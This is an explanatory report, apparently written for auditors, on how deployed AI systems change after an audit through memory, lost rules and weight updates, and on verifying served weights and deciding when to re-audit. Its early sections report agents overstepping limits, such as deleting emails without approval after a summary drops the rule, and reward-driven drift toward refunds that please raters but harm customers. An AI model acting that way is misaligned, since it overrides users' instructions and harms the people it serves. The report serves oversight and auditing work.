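In a second experiment, a customer-service agent stored its past actions with the ratings it received. The researchers checked it on 10 test questions after every 10 rounds of simulated conversations. Its behavior was stable up to round 50. The agent then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and from then on associated refunds with good ratings. By round 60, it had become much less safe. An audit at round 50 would have missed the problem. This was a single run with few questions, so it shows that one event can be enough to change an agent's behavior, but not how often that happens.

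They also gave leading models memories written by hand, in 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had earned good ratings but harmed the customer or the company. Without memory, none of the tested models did so. Because the researchers wrote these histories to tempt the models, the 60% figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, but the comparison with zero shows that the memory caused the behavior.

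### Rules that disappear from summaries

A system can also change because it loses information. When a conversation approaches the limit of how much text the model can process, the software replaces it with a summary, a step called *compaction*. The summary may omit the rule the user stated at the start.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user approved. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction and a neutral message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the rule. In a broader test with long conversations, the summarising methods kept only 17% of such rules on average. Most of the models in that test were small or open ones, and the researchers assembled many of the conversations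 from unrelated pieces.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found the same problem with stronger models on long programming tasks. In one benchmark, the agent must not copy the original program, use the internet or submit work that isn't original. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Yet for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models that could read a million tokens, earlier and more frequent compaction hardly affected the task scores. An agent can reread its own files to check its progress, but the rules exist only in the conversation. A capability test may therefore give the same result before and after the agent loses the rules.

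In real sessions with users, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. According to *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), a compactor that doesn't distinguish between kinds of sentences treats safety rules like any other text.

The main cause seems to be the missing rule, not the shorter context. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents overstepped their authority 87% of the time when given a summary that left out the restrictions, but never when given the full conversation or a summary that kept the restrictions. The 87% comes from four areas chosen because failures were common there, so it isn't a typical rate.

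### Test the memory separately from the model

An auditor can separate these effects with four tests. Each requires a model snapshot that is still in service and a copy of the memory from the day of the audit, including instruction files and session settings.

The auditor should restore the memory after every question, or work on disposable copies. Otherwise the system may store the audit questions and its own answers, and the audit will change the system it is measuring.

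**Compare empty, audit-day and current memory.** The auditor runs the audit questions with each of the three memories on the same snapshot, in random order and on the same day. If A is the score in the original audit and s(M) is today's score with memory M, then

s(M_now) − A = [s(M_now) − s(M_audit)] + [s(M_audit) − A]

The first bracket is the effect of what the system has stored since the audit. The second covers everything else, including the weights, the serving system and chance.

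In the expenses example, suppose the audit consists of 100 claims, of which 20 are meals between €40 and €60. The assistant handled 97 claims correctly in the audit. Today it handles 78 correctly with its current memory, 96 with the audit-day memory and 90 with none. The new memory therefore accounts for 18 of the 19 extra errors. All 18 are on meals between €40 and €60, which suggests that the false note is the cause. The assistant does better with the audit-day memory than with none, so the older notes are useful and the company should delete only the false note.

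If the note that caused the change is harder to spot, the auditor can remove half of the new entries, retest, and repeat the process on the half that contains the cause. With 64 new entries, six rounds are enough to find a single cause. This won't work if the behavior needs two notes together, or if several notes have the same effect. The auditor can search weekly copies of the memory the same way to find when the change happened.

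The auditor copies the current memory into a new account that uses the same snapshot, tools and instructions. If the new account also approves the €45 lunch, the copied memory is enough to cause the behavior. If it doesn't, the auditor may have missed part of the state, such as a hidden summary, or the original account may have something the new one lacks, such as its own adapter. Tablan and colleagues made this kind of transfer between two models when they exchanged the models' notes. Keeping the model the same is better for finding a cause, because another model might respond to the same notes differently.

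An auditor can test whether the system is still learning by **making its memory read-only**. The auditor starts two copies with the same memory and gives them the same series of tasks and feedback, but lets only one write to its memory. Afterwards, both answer the same new questions with writing switched off. If only the copy that could write has changed, it learned through its memory. If both have changed equally, something else caused the change, perhaps an update to the serving system during the test. A system that also consolidates its memory into its weights, as ENGRAM does, could keep changing after the auditor blocks new notes.

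**The auditor restores the instructions from the audit** word for word and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues restated the rule after compaction, unauthorised deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13, compared with none before compaction, so the missing rule explains more than half of the increase. The rest is likely because summaries could also redescribe the job as deleting emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions. *Governance Decay* (2026) uses a fuller design that tests the same situation with the rule present, compacted, absent and pinned in place, which separates the effect of losing a rule from the effect of a long conversation.

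| Result | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Only the current memory produces the new behavior | Something stored since the audit causes it |
| All three memories produce it | The cause is in the weights, the serving system or instructions outside the memory |
| Audit-day and current memory give the same results, but empty memory doesn't | Memory matters, but hasn't changed the tested behavior since the audit |
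| The behavior moves with the memory to a fresh instance | The copied memory is sufficient to cause it |
| Only the copy that can write changes | The system learns from use through its memory |
| Old instructions bring back the old behavior | A lost or altered instruction was the cause |
| Old instructions bring it back only partly | Other parts of the retained state have changed as well |

A null result with the current memory may only mean that the system didn't use that memory. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) separates three faults that look alike from outside: the system never stored the information, stored it but failed to find it, or found it but didn't act on it. The auditor can tell them apart by looking for the note in the store, then in the text the model received. If the €60 note is in the store but missing from the model's input, the assistant may handle the audit's claims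 correctly and still get a differently worded claim wrong later.

If the provider holds the session, the auditor may be unable to export or freeze its memory. The next best option is to replay the saved inputs up to the audit date in a new session and compare that session with the current one. This is only an approximation, because the model may answer differently and write different notes the second time. Where that difference matters, the provider should supply the stored state.

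### The dispute over the word "learning"

Some people object to calling this learning because, in machine learning, a model learns when training adjusts its parameters. They argue that a frozen model acquires nothing by reading a note, since it is exactly the same model once the note is gone. Otherwise, a shop's price list would also learn whenever someone edited it. Memory also can't give a model an ability that no text in its input could bring out. A headline that a pinned model "has learned from its users" would also lead readers to think the provider had broken its promise about the weights, even though it may have kept it.

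The objection is right about the model, but customers use a system that includes the memory. On a common definition, a system learns if its performance at some task improves with experience, wherever that improvement is stored. Tablan and colleagues call their result continual learning, and Zhou and colleagues list "deployment-time learning" alongside pre-training and fine-tuning. The price list is different because somebody else decides what goes into it and it does nothing by itself, whereas the expenses assistant picked out a rule from a conversation, stored it and applied it to new cases.

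Auditors have another reason to use the broad definition of learning, because they examine behavior, which can change with experience without improving. The coding agent whose refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% would be just as dangerous if the change were called "accumulated context". Under the narrow definition, an auditor could correctly report that the system doesn't learn, and readers would wrongly expect it to behave the same way next month.

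It is still useful to distinguish weights from memory because the remedies differ. A company can read a note, see who wrote it and quickly delete it, but it can't do that with a change spread over billions of weights. For the expenses assistant, the report could state: "According to the provider, the weights have not changed since the audit. The assistant learns from employees' messages through a memory that all employees share, and a note it saved after the audit makes it approve meals above the limit."

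## Verify the weights with the provider's cooperation

In the expenses example, the auditor had only the provider's word that the weights had not changed. If the provider cooperates and gives inside access, the auditor can check this by comparing the weights themselves, number by number. This would show even small changes that outside tests can miss.

### Hash the weight files

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code computed from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. If one weight in the file changes, the code changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. Nobody can work out a model's weights from its hash, so a company can publish the hash without revealing a closed model's weights.

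On audit day, the auditor does the following:

1. List every file the server loads, including adapters, the tokenizer and configuration files.
2. Hash each file on the provider's machine, with software the auditor trusts.
3. Hash the sorted list of file names and hashes, which gives one code for the whole model.
4. Keep the list and the final code, and repeat the procedure at the next check.

Hashing the weights takes little time. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a machine that hashes one gigabyte per second finishes in less than two and a half minutes.

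If the hashes match, the files are identical. If they don't, the weights may still be the same, because splitting a model over more files or saving it in another format also changes the hashes. Hashing the weight values in a fixed order avoids this problem. Hashes also can't show how much the weights changed, since one step of fine-tuning and a completely new model both produce an unrelated hash. To measure the change, the auditor needs both versions of the weights and can subtract one from the other.

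A hash check verifies the weights only at the moment of hashing. At Composer's pace of one new version every five hours, an auditor who hashed the weights once a day would see about one version in five.

### Signed releases and pinned commits

A developer can sign the list of hashes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This is useful when another company serves the model, because the auditor can compare the files on that company's servers with the developer's signed list.

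A valid signature shows that the key holder approved these files, but not that they are the current release, because signatures on older releases remain valid. A provider that quietly returned to an older version would still pass this check, so the auditor should also record the version.

A commit on Hugging Face identifies the version. Its ID is a hash of the repository's contents and history, so the publisher can't alter an old commit without changing the ID. The auditor should put the full commit ID in the download command and save it with the results.

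### Why a correct file is not enough

Suppose the auditor hashes a provider's files on Monday and confirms they are correct, then sends a request to the endpoint on Tuesday. The hashes don't show that those files produced the answer. The server may have loaded another model, rounded the weights to 8 bits or added an adapter, or the router may have sent the request to a different machine.

Ordinary logs don't prove which weights produced an answer. Amazon Bedrock, for example, can record each request and its answer, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that such a log proves only that the request took place.

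### Attestation by secure hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is an isolated part of a processor that protects a program from everything else on the machine, including the machine's owner. *Attestation* is a statement, signed by the chip, of which software is running there. To cover the weights as well, it can work like this:

1. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it.
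2. The inference program hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the result to the record.
3. The auditor sends a random number.
4. The chip signs the record, the random number and the public key of the server's encrypted connection. The signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
5. The auditor checks the signature, compares the hashes with the expected ones, and sends the test requests over that same connection.

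The random number stops the provider from replaying an old statement. The connection key ensures the requests go to the machine that made the statement.

Cai and colleagues measured how much the secure mode slowed Llama-3 8B on one Nvidia H100. With 64 simultaneous requests, it cut throughput by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. With a single request, it cut throughput by 15.4%, and the wait for the first token grew by 9% to 16%. Large models run on many chips at once, so results from one small model on one chip don't establish how much the secure mode would slow them.

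The auditor now has to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider's word. But the provider still has physical access to the machine, and according to noze, Nvidia's documentation for the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the secure mode's protections. The auditor also needs to know what the measured software does, so the provider has to publish the code or let the auditor inspect it.

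Step 2 matters most for detecting weight changes in use. OpenClaw-RL loads new weights into running serving software. If the measured program can load weights without hashing them each time, the attestation stays valid while the weights change. Attestation also doesn't detect faults in approved software. A server with Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug would have given a correct attestation, because it was running the software that Anthropic had deployed.

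Companies already use attestation commercially, but mostly for purposes other than verifying weights. In Google's Private AI Compute, a machine gets its credentials only after its attestation matches Google's "internal reference values". An outside auditor would need those values to repeat the check. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design in which a server releases decryption keys only to machines that started with the approved software. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the design as a way to protect model weights and users' data. The same method could show customers which model answered them, if Anthropic measured the weights and shared the results.

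### TOPLOC

TOPLOC, a 2025 method, needs no special hardware. It uses *activations*, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text. While generating an answer, the provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer and encodes them as a polynomial. The record takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer.

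To check an answer, the verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and compares the activations with the record. Rounding varies between machines and causes small differences, so the verifier accepts any within a set threshold. The verifier needs the weights, so for a closed model the auditor would have to run the check on the provider's premises, using files whose hash matches the one from audit day.

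*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes TOPLOC in practice. The project trained a reasoning model using computers whose owners it had no reason to trust. Its validators checked answers up to 100 times as fast as those computers generated them. They could check a random selection, pay for valid batches and penalise invalid ones.

The penalty has to be large enough for the share of batches checked. Suppose a cheat saves an amount g per batch, the payment is r, the penalty is f, and a fraction q of batches gets a reliable check. Cheating doesn't pay if

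g < q(r + f)

If using a smaller model saves half the payment and the validators check one batch in ten, the penalty must be more than four times the payment.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small deviations such as quantization. The recorded activations do contain the necessary information, since a classifier trained on them detected 4-bit storage from a few tokens.

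The second weakness is that the record shows only that the right model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider could write an answer with a small model, run the large one over it and submit a perfect record. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this saves nothing, because the provider still has to run the large model. But they also note that a model often processes finished text three to five times as fast as it generates new text, so the cheat might still save a good deal.

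### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues propose a check that covers the choice of tokens too. Token-DiFR relies on the fact that software picks tokens with numbers from a random generator, which produces the same numbers again if it starts from the same *seed*. In a common procedure, the software adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, to each token's score ℓᵢ:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

It then picks the token with the highest z. A verifier who knows the seed can recreate the noise and find out which token the software should have picked. The steps are:

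1. The auditor sends a request with a seed, and the provider answers as usual.
2. The auditor runs the prompt and the answer through a trusted copy of the model and adds the noise from the same seed.
3. For each position, the auditor subtracts the z of the provider's token from the highest z. If both picked the same token, the result is 0.
4. The auditor caps extreme values, averages over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs on different machines.

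For example, suppose the tokens "river", "lake" and "sofa" have scores of 2.0, 1.6 and −3.0. At temperature 1, noise of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 gives totals of 2.1, 2.2 and −2.8, so the auditor expects "lake". If the provider's answer has "river" instead, rounding could explain the mismatch, because the two totals differ by only 0.1. Rounding can't explain "sofa", whose total is 5.0 lower than that of "lake".

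In tests with three open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit storage almost perfectly from 300 tokens, but needed about 1,000 to 5,000 to detect a less precise *KV cache*, the model's working memory for the current text. Karvonen and colleagues also report detecting 8-bit weights, which the text tests described earlier often missed, within a few thousand tokens. The provider does no extra work, and the auditor pays a few dollars per million tokens to run one pass over each answer.

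The results were weaker when the provider and the verifier used different chips. For the largest of the three models, the simple average of the token scores could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, though other ways of combining the scores worked better. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested the method with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model generates tokens for the larger model to check. They also did not include a fine-tuned model among their altered configurations, so it's unknown how well the method would detect a small update from a week of use.

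The auditor should choose the seed, because a provider who chose it after answering could look for one that fits a substitute model's answer. Sampling at temperature 0 adds no noise and needs no seed, so anyone can already test a provider of open models this way. But a dishonest provider could pass that test by serving the right model only at temperature 0.

If the provider can also record activations, *Activation-DiFR* needs far fewer tokens. The provider compresses the activations to a few numbers by multiplying them by a random matrix that both sides know. The auditor then compares these numbers with those from the trusted copy. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit storage almost perfectly. Like TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR doesn't check how the software picked the tokens.

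### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof of inference lets the auditor check an answer without having the weights or trusting any hardware. The provider first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a code that works much like a hash. For each answer, it proves that the committed weights, the prompt and the seed produce exactly that text. The proof is *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing else.

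Checking a calculation can be much faster than repeating it. To check whether C is the product of two matrices A and B, a verifier can pick a random vector r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. If the verifier picks r from a large enough set of numbers, a wrong C almost never passes. The *sumcheck protocol* extends this idea so that the verifier needs only the commitment and some extra data from the provider.

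The best-known system, zkLLM from 2024, uses this protocol. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured it on Llama-2-7B, where a 183-kilobyte proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. For Llama-2-13B, Karvonen and colleagues report 986 seconds for the commitment and 803 seconds for the proof. They also cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days.

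That estimate is probably much too high, because it counts a separate proof for every token, when a single proof can cover all the tokens in a text. According to *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024), zkLLM's time of roughly 15 minutes is for an input of 2,048 tokens.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) does this. On one graphics card, it produces a proof for a 4,096-token text from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The proof is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

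At that price, an auditor could ask for proofs of 100 past answers for $6.40. If another model had written 5% of all answers, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them 99.4% of the time, and the provider couldn't produce a valid proof for it. The provider must send a hash of each answer along with the answer itself, before knowing which answers the auditor will choose.

The main difficulty is that the proof requires exact arithmetic, while ordinary inference rounds differently from run to run. Sable therefore proves an integer version of the model, which the provider has to serve to its customers. Given the same preceding text, the integer version's most likely next token differs from the 16-bit model's at about 14% of positions. An audit of the 16-bit model doesn't automatically apply to the integer version, so the auditor should audit the integer version.

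Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so it is suitable only for open models. Solberg, who develops a competing system, compares Sable with FlashProve, which Anthropic released in 2026 and which hides the weights. FlashProve has proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, at about 111 tokens per second on one H100. It checks one token per proof by default, and it doesn't check random sampling.

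Claims about more convenient systems call for caution. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to provide proofs for commercial endpoints without changing how they serve their models, even with hidden prompts. But the main timing used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, the proof took 450 seconds, and Song lists part of the zero-knowledge argument as unfinished.

Two companies sell or plan to sell such proofs. Lagrange (2025) released DeepProve. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), DeepProve took 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, on 32 processor threads. Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and reports 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one H100. noze found that Attestable had not named its proof system or published enough for outsiders to repeat the measurement.

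Some methods reduce the computation needed by proving only part of the model's calculation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider commits to a whole calculation and then proves only a sample of the model's layers. The method has run on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but only once. Fine-tuning that alters every layer would show up in any sample. If an adapter alters one layer out of 80 and the provider must prove 8 at random, the chance of checking the altered layer is 10%. The lightweight protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a calculation on Llama-2-7B, then reveals a few randomly chosen parts of it. It assumes that a different model would produce recognisably different activations, so it offers weaker assurance than a cryptographic guarantee.

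### Records to request

These methods check individual answers or machines. To find out what happened between the checks, the auditor needs the provider's records:

- **A map from names to weights.** For each model name, it gives the weight hash, the numerical precision, the start and end times, the regions and the share of traffic.
- **Deployment and rollback logs.** Besides the changes listed earlier, they cover every load of weights on a server, including failed rollouts and trials on part of the traffic.
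- **A list of adapters.** It gives each adapter's hash, its base model, the accounts that use it and the dates.
- **Training-job records.** These are the checkpoint, data and reward records described earlier.
- **Prompts.** The auditor needs every dated version of the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any text that the provider adds.
- **Memory.** The export includes notes, summaries, skills and scheduled tasks, with the author and time of each entry.

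The customer should keep its own record of requests too. On Bedrock, this logging is off by default, and turning it on after a problem won't recover earlier requests.

The auditor should compare the records with each other. Suppose the map shows the same weights behind a name from January to June. But the training records contain a job from March 10 that started from those weights and produced new ones with a different hash, and the deployment log shows a server loading the new weights on March 12. The map is then wrong or incomplete, which the auditor couldn't have known from the map alone.

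The provider can make the log hard to rewrite by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If the auditor receives the latest hash h every week, the provider can't edit a March log entry in June without changing hashes the auditor already has. But the provider could have left a weight change out of the log in March. Unannounced checks of running servers can reveal such omissions. If a provider serves unlogged weights on 10% of days, checks on 22 random days have a 90% chance of catching it at least once.

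### What each kind of evidence covers

Even a perfect proof of the weights can't show whether the system has learned through its memory. A provider could use the same commitment to prove the expenses assistant's answers from before and after the false €60 note, because the same weights produced them. The saved note is part of the later input, and the proof doesn't cover how that input was put together.

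| Evidence | Weights (W) | Serving system (S) | Instructions (C) | Memory (M) | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weight files | The stored files, exactly | No | No | No | The moment of hashing, not the next day |
| Signature or commit | The publisher's version | No | No | No | The moment of checking |
| Attestation | The loaded weights, if the software hashes every load | The measured software, including its faults | Only prompts built into that software | No | Until the machine restarts or loads something new |
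| TOPLOC | The weights that processed the text, approximately | Large numerical changes, but not sampling | No | No | The checked answers |
| Token-DiFR | The weights that produced the answer, approximately | Numerical changes and sampling | No | No | The checked answers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights, exactly | The proven arithmetic, and sampling in some systems | No | No | The proven answers |
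| Name map and deployment logs | The provider's account | The provider's account | No | No | The logged period, if the logs are complete |
| Exports of prompts and memory | No | Prompts that the provider adds | Yes | Yes | The dates of the exports |

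## Decide when a change requires a new audit

Once the auditor knows what has changed, they have to decide whether the old results still apply. Regulators face a similar problem with certified products, and several official texts set out which changes call for a new assessment. These texts serve different purposes, so the same change can require a new assessment under one but not another.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

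The European Union's AI Act puts many of its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems, such as tools that rank job applicants or safety components in machines. Before such a system goes on the market, it needs a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness, human oversight and other matters. (The Act calls the company responsible for the system its "provider", even if the system runs on another company's model. To avoid confusion with the provider of the endpoint, this section calls that company the vendor.)

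A *substantial modification* makes the system legally new, so it needs a new conformity assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the definition in Article 3(23). It covers a change that

- happens after the system has gone on the market or into service,
- was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", and
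- affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

The definition refers to the AI system and doesn't mention weights, so a change in S or C can qualify, not just a change in W. The European Commission's page for *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, gives a new operating system as an example. The recital is also broader than the article, because it includes any change that "may affect" compliance. A recital can help interpret an article but can't override it, so a change with uncertain effects is a borderline case.

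Under Article 43(4), changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after release don't count as a substantial modification if the vendor determined them in advance, had them assessed and put them in the technical documentation. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

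Article 15(4), as adopted in 2024, covers *feedback loops*, in which a learning system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose a recruiting tool favors graduates of one university, recruiters mostly interview the people it recommends, and the tool then learns from those interviews. Vendors must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible, even under a plan that permits weekly retraining.

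None of these high-risk rules applies yet. Most were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes part of the compliance burden to delays in technical standards and in member states' preparations. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply generally come under them only after a significant change in design. According to CERRE, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

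### When a customer's fine-tuning makes a new provider

The Act has separate rules for *general-purpose models*, such as the large language models behind most endpoints. A company that modifies one can become a provider itself, with its own legal duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the Commission assumes such a change if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original training used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

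Few modifications come close to the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning all its weights on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 1/50,000 of the threshold. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a modifier that passes the threshold has duties only for its own modification.

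A company can use the threshold to determine whether it has become a provider, but an auditor shouldn't use it to decide whether to retest. The threshold measures how much computation went into the modification, and even a short fine-tuning run can change how a model responds to dangerous requests. Rewriting a system prompt or saving a note uses no training computation.

### Change control plans for medical devices

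The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers get approval for future changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The current guidance is its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises the three parts of a plan: the planned modifications; the method for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their impact.

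The manufacturer submits the plan with its marketing application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

Both the FDA's plans and the EU's exception for learning systems depend on a description written before the change. The FDA reviews the plan, whereas the Act lets vendors of most stand-alone high-risk systems carry out their own conformity assessment. Under the Act, such a vendor could therefore write a very broad plan and approve it without an outside check. CERRE points out that vendors can choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment, because its breadth determines how often they or others must repeat it.

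In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA also distinguished *locked* algorithms from *adaptive* ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behavior through a defined learning process. The distinction works well for a program that measures tumors, but less well for a language model with fixed weights, which doesn't learn from use but can give different answers to the same question. Under a literal reading of the definitions, such a model is neither locked nor adaptive.

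### Continuous learning in ISO/IEC 22989

The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines continuous learning as "incremental training" that takes place "on an ongoing basis" while the system is in operation. It defines training in terms of a model's parameters, so continuous learning in this sense is close to changing a model's parameters while it is in use.

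Changing a model's parameters during operation isn't the same as training it "on an ongoing basis". The GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed parameters in operation, but a single release probably doesn't count as ongoing training. Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer clearly does. The standard defines terms but sets no threshold for a new audit, so a system that meets the definition may or may not need one.

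### Four changes to a recruiting tool

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that ranks job applicants by sending their CVs to a hosted language model. The tool is high-risk under the AI Act. The table applies each definition to four possible changes. The FDA columns are for a hypothetical medical device built the same way.

| Change | EU AI Act | FDA change control plan | FDA's 2019 distinction | ISO/IEC 22989 |
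|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online weight updates | Not substantial if predetermined and assessed; otherwise depends on their effect | Covered if the plan describes them | Adaptive | Continuous learning |
| Re-pointed alias | Open: depends on the first assessment and the effect | Covered only if the plan includes the new model and its validation | Open: it compares algorithms, not names | Not continuous learning by itself |
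| Changed safety classifier | Open: depends on the effect on compliance | Covered only if planned | Not adaptive, unless the classifier learns from use | Not continuous learning, unless the classifier trains on use |
| Accumulated memory, fixed weights | Open | Open | Open | Not continuous learning |

**Online weight updates** are the clearest case. Suppose the vendor's plan allows weekly retraining on recruiters' reactions, as long as accuracy stays above 90% and selection rates for men and women differ by less than 5 percentage points. An update within those limits isn't a substantial modification. If the gap reaches 8 points, the exception no longer applies, and the vendor has to decide whether the change affects compliance, which it probably does. It's less clear how specific a plan must be. A plan such as "The model will improve with use" would cover almost any update, and it's hard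 to see how anyone could have assessed it in advance.

**A re-pointed alias** doesn't fit the exception for learning, because the new snapshot didn't arise from the tool's own learning. It may still count as foreseen under the general definition. CERRE discusses a similar case, in which a vendor replaces a recruiting tool's underlying model and its accuracy changes significantly. It concludes that the answer depends on what was anticipated in the first assessment. A vendor can plan for new models by setting a test that each must pass before release. With an alias, though, the endpoint's provider may switch models before the vendor can run that test, so in practice such a plan needs pinned versions.

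**A changed classifier** counts as a change to the system even if the language model stays the same. CERRE lists new filters, replaced guardrails and altered safety thresholds among the changes that may affect compliance. Whether a particular change does so depends on the facts. A new classifier that blocks CVs mentioning a prison sentence could affect who gets a job, while one that only blocks malicious files more quickly probably doesn't affect compliance.

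**Accumulated memory** is the hardest case. Suppose a recruiter tells the tool that people with career breaks rarely work out, and the tool saves the remark and ranks such applicants lower from then on. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits this case well. The Act refers to "learnable parameters" when it defines training data, so its drafters could have limited learning to parameters but didn't. But the Act also defines input data as data on the basis of which a system produces an output, and a saved note fits that description too. On that reading, the tool has received a new input and hasn't changed.

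Even if the note counts as a change, it isn't clear who made it. Under Article 25, a customer who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the vendor's legal duties. The article has no exception for changes that staff make through conversation, so a recruiter could perhaps trigger this with one remark, though that would be odd. The legal classification matters less for a behavioral audit, since the note affects applicants either way.

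### Full repeat, partial repeat or logged note

Auditors can't rely on the legal texts alone to decide when a change requires a new audit, because a change that legally needs no new assessment can still make old test results useless. But the texts do suggest two useful practices. The first is to agree on a change plan during the first audit that lists the expected changes, the tests for each and the limits on acceptable results. The second is to repeat only the tests on aspects that the change affected. According to CERRE's summary, the EU's Blue Guide to product rules allows manufacturers to do this even after a substantial modification.

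Repeating the full audit is the safe choice when nobody can say which behaviors a change might affect. If the change plausibly affects only certain behaviors, and a few tests confirm this, a partial repeat is enough.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A different snapshot behind the name | Full repeat |
| A new purpose, or tools that allow new kinds of action | Full repeat |
| A confirmed change in outputs with no known cause | Full repeat |
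| Weights that update in use | Short test on every version; full repeat on a fixed schedule or when a result leaves the agreed limits |
| Lower numerical precision | Partial repeat, with the hardest tasks and those closest to a limit |
| A new classifier, filter or threshold | Partial repeat, with the topics it screens and harmless requests that resemble them |
| A revised system prompt | Partial repeat, with the tasks the revision concerns |
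| New entries in memory | Partial repeat with empty, audit-day and current memory |
| New hardware or numerical code | Logged note if the outputs stay within the variation in the baseline; otherwise a partial repeat |

A partial repeat can miss side effects, such as the one from Claude Code's length limit, because the auditor has to guess what the change affects. Every partial repeat should therefore include a random sample of tasks from the rest of the audit. If a change breaks 10% of the tasks that the system used to pass reliably, a random sample of 30 of them has about a 96% chance of including at least one broken task.

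A limit also has to allow for chance variation. Suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly and each audit uses 400 new questions. The difference between two audits then has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. If a drop of 2 points triggers a full repeat audit, an unchanged system will trigger one about 17% of the time.

Small changes can add up here too, so the plan should compare each update with the audit-day results. If it instead lets each update score up to 2 points below the previous version, five updates that each lose 1.5 points will all pass and leave the system 7.5 points worse. CERRE suggests that the EU could similarly require a periodic check of whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, though CERRE would weigh that against the cost of compliance.

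A change to one system can also require testing another. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds after surgery. An update that makes the first system more accurate may degrade the second, because the second system's vendor validated it on the old estimates. The auditor should list every system that uses the changed system's output and test those too.

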